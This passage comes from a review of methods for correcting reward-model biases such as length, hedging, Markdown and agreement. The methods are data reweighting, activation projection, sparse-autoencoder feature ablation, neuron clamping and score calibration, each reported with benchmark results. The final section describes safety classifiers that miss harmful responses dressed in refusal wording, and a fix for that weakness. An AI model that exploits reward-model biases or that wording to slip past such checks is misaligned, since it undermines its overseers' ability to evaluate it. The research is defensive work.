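To check the explanation, the researchers reset the weights of these pairs to 1 and retrained. Easy accuracy on the harmless but alarming prompts fell by 13.3 points instead of 44.1, and the gain on Hard pairs remained. These pairs, less than 3% of the data, had therefore caused about two-thirds of the drop. An advantage of working on the data is that someone can read the pair behind every weight.

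The finer target sets a separate goal for each of the three groups in each of five kinds of prompt. It limited the Easy loss on harmless but alarming prompts to 1.7 points without manual correction. However, it reversed the labels of 18.1% of training pairs (the main target reversed 5.3%) and lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 three times as much as the main target did.

### Would a simple length correction do as well?

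The weights from the main target tended to be lower the longer the chosen response was compared with the rejected one (correlation −0.23). Length explains only about 5% of the variation in the weights, but that is more than any other surface feature explains. Formatting had almost no separate influence, since its correlations with the weights nearly vanished among pairs of similar length.

The length-only row in the table comes from a reweighting based only on that difference in length. It overcorrected badly, lowering Easy accuracy to 46.3% and raising Hard accuracy to 72.0%, so the model now favoured the plainer answer. But this was not a fair test of the simple method, because the formula Wang and colleagues used made the correction very strong. A pair whose difference in length was one standard deviation above average received a weight of about −1.5, so the model trained on the reversed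 label with more than the usual weight. They acknowledge that a weaker version might do better, so the experiment doesn't rule out other length corrections.

RM-Bench also supplied both the target and the main test, and the researchers consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so neither benchmark is a clean test. Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on high-end graphics processors, and each target also required a full retraining. Some of this computation can be shared across models, because the same weights raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points on a smaller Gemma model and 13.6 on a larger one, though by only 2.8 on a Llama model.

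Collecting and filtering much more data has produced better results on this benchmark. Wang and colleagues quote scores of 97.0% on Easy pairs and 86.5% on Hard pairs for the Skywork Llama model, which was trained on 26 million curated pairs. These scores show no sign of a trade-off between the two. Yet the same model gives higher scores for triple spacing and lower scores for hedges and verbose mathematics. Curation seems to work well against the biases that developers look for, though it can overcorrect, and it can easily miss other biases.

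### Removing a direction from the activations

Fein and colleagues left the training data alone and edited the network's activations, which requires no retraining. Their method, null-space projection, works on the activations at the last token, just before the final step that turns them into a score. To find the direction that represents length, they average the activations for verbose correct solutions, subtract the average for concise correct solutions to the same questions, and scale the result to length 1. Call this direction p. When the model scores a new response with activations h, they replace h with

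h′ = h − α(p·h)p.

The dot product p·h measures how far h extends along p, and α sets the strength of the correction. Setting α = 1 removes the entire component of h along p.

In two dimensions, suppose the activations average (5, 5) for verbose solutions and (2, 1) for concise ones. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives p = (0.6, 0.8). Let the score be the first activation minus twice the second.

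| Solution | h | p·h | h′ | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise, correct | (2, 1) | 2 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 2 |
| Verbose, correct | (5, 5) | 7 | (0.8, −0.6) | −5 | 2 |
| Concise, wrong | (1.2, 1.6) | 2 | (0, 0) | −2 | 0 |

Before the correction, this model penalises verbosity so heavily that it scores the wrong solution above the verbose correct one. Afterwards, it scores both correct solutions equally and above the wrong one.

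Because the final step here is a weighted sum, changing its weights would have the same effect as changing the activations. If w is the original list of weights, the new list is w − (w·p)p, which in the example turns (1, −2) into (1.6, −1.2). So full-strength projection is a small correction to the last layer of the network, which is why it takes little compute and why it can't fix everything.

On school mathematics, the projection significantly narrowed the score gap between concise and verbose correct solutions, both for the older model that scored verbose solutions higher and for the newer ones that scored them lower. When the five reward models chose among 64 solutions to the same question, the average absolute correlation between score and length fell from 0.076 to 0.007. The accuracy of the chosen solutions rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%, so most of the remaining errors had little to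 do with length.

The hedging direction came from hedged and direct versions of the same answers. After this direction was projected out, every model tended to score the direct version higher when it had ranked the right answer first, and the hedged version higher when it hadn't. The general penalty on hedging had hidden this weaker pattern.

Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1% after the hedging correction and fell to 69.3% after the length correction. Fein and colleagues describe this as no meaningful loss, but their statistical test allowed for a drop of up to 5 points. That is about the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models on the benchmark.

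### Why some biases resist a linear correction

Projecting an unwanted feature out of a model's activations works when the feature's direction encodes little else. Length, hedging and the position of an answer come fairly close to meeting this condition. Researchers can change each of them while keeping the answer the same, so most of the difference in activations comes from the feature they want to remove. The separation is still imperfect, and correcting for position clearly helped only three of the five models.

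Projection can also remove useful information when the direction carries some, as a related experiment on stated confidence shows. Fein and colleagues added a label of low, medium or high confidence to correct answers and checked which label each reward model scored highest. Ideally, a model should prefer high confidence on the questions it gets right. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the correlation between preferred confidence and accuracy was 0.18, and full-strength projection raised it to 0.39. Skywork-Llama-8B's preference for confidence was partly justified, and full-strength projection removed the justified part too, lowering the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13. At half strength, the correlation stayed at 0.35.

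This problem is more severe for agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues could not reduce the models' agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other damage. The models ranked the right answers first before the user suggested anything. If agreement had only added a bonus along its own direction, removing that bonus would have restored this ranking. The direction must therefore have overlapped with information the models used to identify correct answers.

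They also class sensitivity to the styles of particular language models as resistant. It is hard to change an answer from one model's style to another's without changing anything else, so there are no clean pairs from which to calculate a direction. The style may also affect the score differently from prompt to prompt, whereas a projection removes the same direction every time.

### Switching off individual features or neurons

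A more selective approach is to break the activations into smaller parts before removing any. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this with sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks trained to rewrite activations as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given text, and then to reconstruct the activations from that list. Individual features are often easier to interpret than individual activations. For example, one feature found in *SteerRM* responds to the double asterisks that mark bold type.

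1. GPT-4.1 mini writes 500 responses in Markdown, then removes the markup to create plain versions with the same words.
2. The reward model processes both versions, and the autoencoders list the features active in each of its first ten layers.
3. The researchers select the ten features that respond most strongly and consistently to Markdown.
4. Whenever the model scores a response, they set these features to zero and pass the reconstructed activations on to the next layer.

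Across six Llama reward models, the method raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 points on RM-Bench's Hard pairs but lowered it by 5.1 on Easy pairs and 1.0 on Normal pairs. It targets only Markdown, which a third of the Hard pairs lack, so a larger gain may not have been possible. Applying the features found on one reward model to another raised the second model's Hard accuracy from 33.9% to 62.3% but cut its Easy accuracy from 91.9% to 54.2%.

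Sun and colleagues argue that the sparse features are essential. When they instead subtracted the average difference between Markdown and plain activations, overall accuracy fell to between 48% and 60%. But they subtracted the same vector from every response, including those with no Markdown. This is not a fair test of linear methods such as Fein and colleagues' projection, which removes only as much of the direction as a response contains. On one model, accuracy after the subtraction was 20.8% on Easy pairs and 81.5% on Hard ones, so the subtraction reversed the preference instead of removing it.

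Sparse autoencoders take a lot of compute to train, and the method depends on a ready-made set for the underlying language model. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* describes CIRM, a method that doesn't use them. It computes the correlation between every neuron's activation and each of five features: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold type and words shared with the prompt. It then fixes the most strongly correlated neurons at their median values, so they no longer vary between responses.

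In the paper's example, a reward model called FsfairX scored two answers about autumn leaves. It gave −3.03 to a long answer with bold type and an invented "autumn hormone", and −3.05 to a short, correct one. Fixing 0.085% of the model's neurons changed the scores to −3.13 and −3.06, so the correct answer scored higher. But the model's Hard accuracy on RM-Bench fell slightly, from 49.8% to 49.0%, and it still chose the longer response 63% of the time when it labelled new training pairs.

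### Correcting the scores afterwards

The simplest correction is a length penalty, for example one point for every 1,000 characters. It works on any reward model, but someone has to choose its size, and the same penalty can be far too large for one model and too small for another.

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, estimate the correction for length from the scores themselves. They assume that each score is the sum of true quality and a bias that depends only on length. They estimate the bias at a given length from the scores of other responses of similar length. Suppose an answer of 2,000 characters scores 3.0 and one of 500 characters scores 2.4. If answers of about those lengths average 2.5 and 1.6, subtracting the averages gives corrected scores of 0.5 and 0.8, so the shorter answer ranks higher. The full version fits a line through the nearby scores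 instead of averaging them, giving more weight to closer lengths and less to outliers.

Correcting the reward models' scores raised accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 3.1 points across 33 models, with changes for individual models ranging from −1.0 to +9.2. Correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on a single ordinary processor.

The CIRM experiments compared these methods on RM-Bench with FsfairX and a smaller reward model, GRM.

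| Correction | GRM, Easy | GRM, Normal | GRM, Hard | FsfairX, Easy | FsfairX, Normal | FsfairX, Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% |
| Length penalty | 84.0% | 71.6% | 51.3% | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% |
| Calibration | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% |
| CIRM | 86.2% | 71.9% | 47.6% | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% |

For GRM, calibration brought the three groups within about 3 points of each other, which is close to the ideal result. It overcorrected FsfairX, which ended up favouring plainer answers. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* treats the loss of Easy accuracy as a drawback and presents CIRM as a way to avoid it. But a model that keeps all its Easy accuracy and gains little on Hard pairs has probably kept most of its style preference.

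Calibration treats any link between length and score as bias, so if longer answers in a collection really are better, it subtracts reward they should keep. It also pools answers to different prompts. If one kind of prompt gets long answers that all score highly, the estimated effect of length will include a difference between prompts, which is irrelevant to choosing among answers to the same prompt. Fein and colleagues make this criticism, and in their test with 64 candidates per prompt, projection reduced the link between length and score more than calibration did.

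The ranking of corrections also depends on the final test. In the CIRM experiments, a Llama model trained on GRM's choices beat GPT-4 Turbo's answers in 47.5% of comparisons, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The length penalty lowered this to 40.2%, and CIRM raised it to 50.1%. After a standard adjustment for the judge's own preference for length, the length penalty came first at 44.5%, followed by CIRM at 41.9% and the uncorrected model at 37.5%. On a Gemma model, the length penalty also raised the average number of exclamation marks per answer from 0.50 to 0.66, so penalising one surface feature may have encouraged another.

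### Suppressing the refusal shortcut in safety classifiers

Feng and colleagues applied a similar internal correction to safety classifiers that treat refusal wording as a sign of a harmless response. They kept the network's weights fixed and learned an on-off switch for each neuron and attention head (a component that passes information between tokens). The training examples included cases where refusal wording had misled the classifier, as well as ordinary refusals and compliant responses where its behaviour was supposed to stay the same.

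Seven classifiers missed an average of 16.4% of harmful responses because of refusal wording. Switching off the selected components, at most 8.6% of the total, reduced this to 3.4%. The classifiers' average F1 score on unmodified responses fell only from 75.3% to 75.0%, and those that also label refusals could still recognise real ones, so the shortcut is at least partly separate from the ability to recognise a refusal. The correction was less complete for the two classifiers that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, which still missed 8.5% and 11.7% of harmful responses because of refusal wording.
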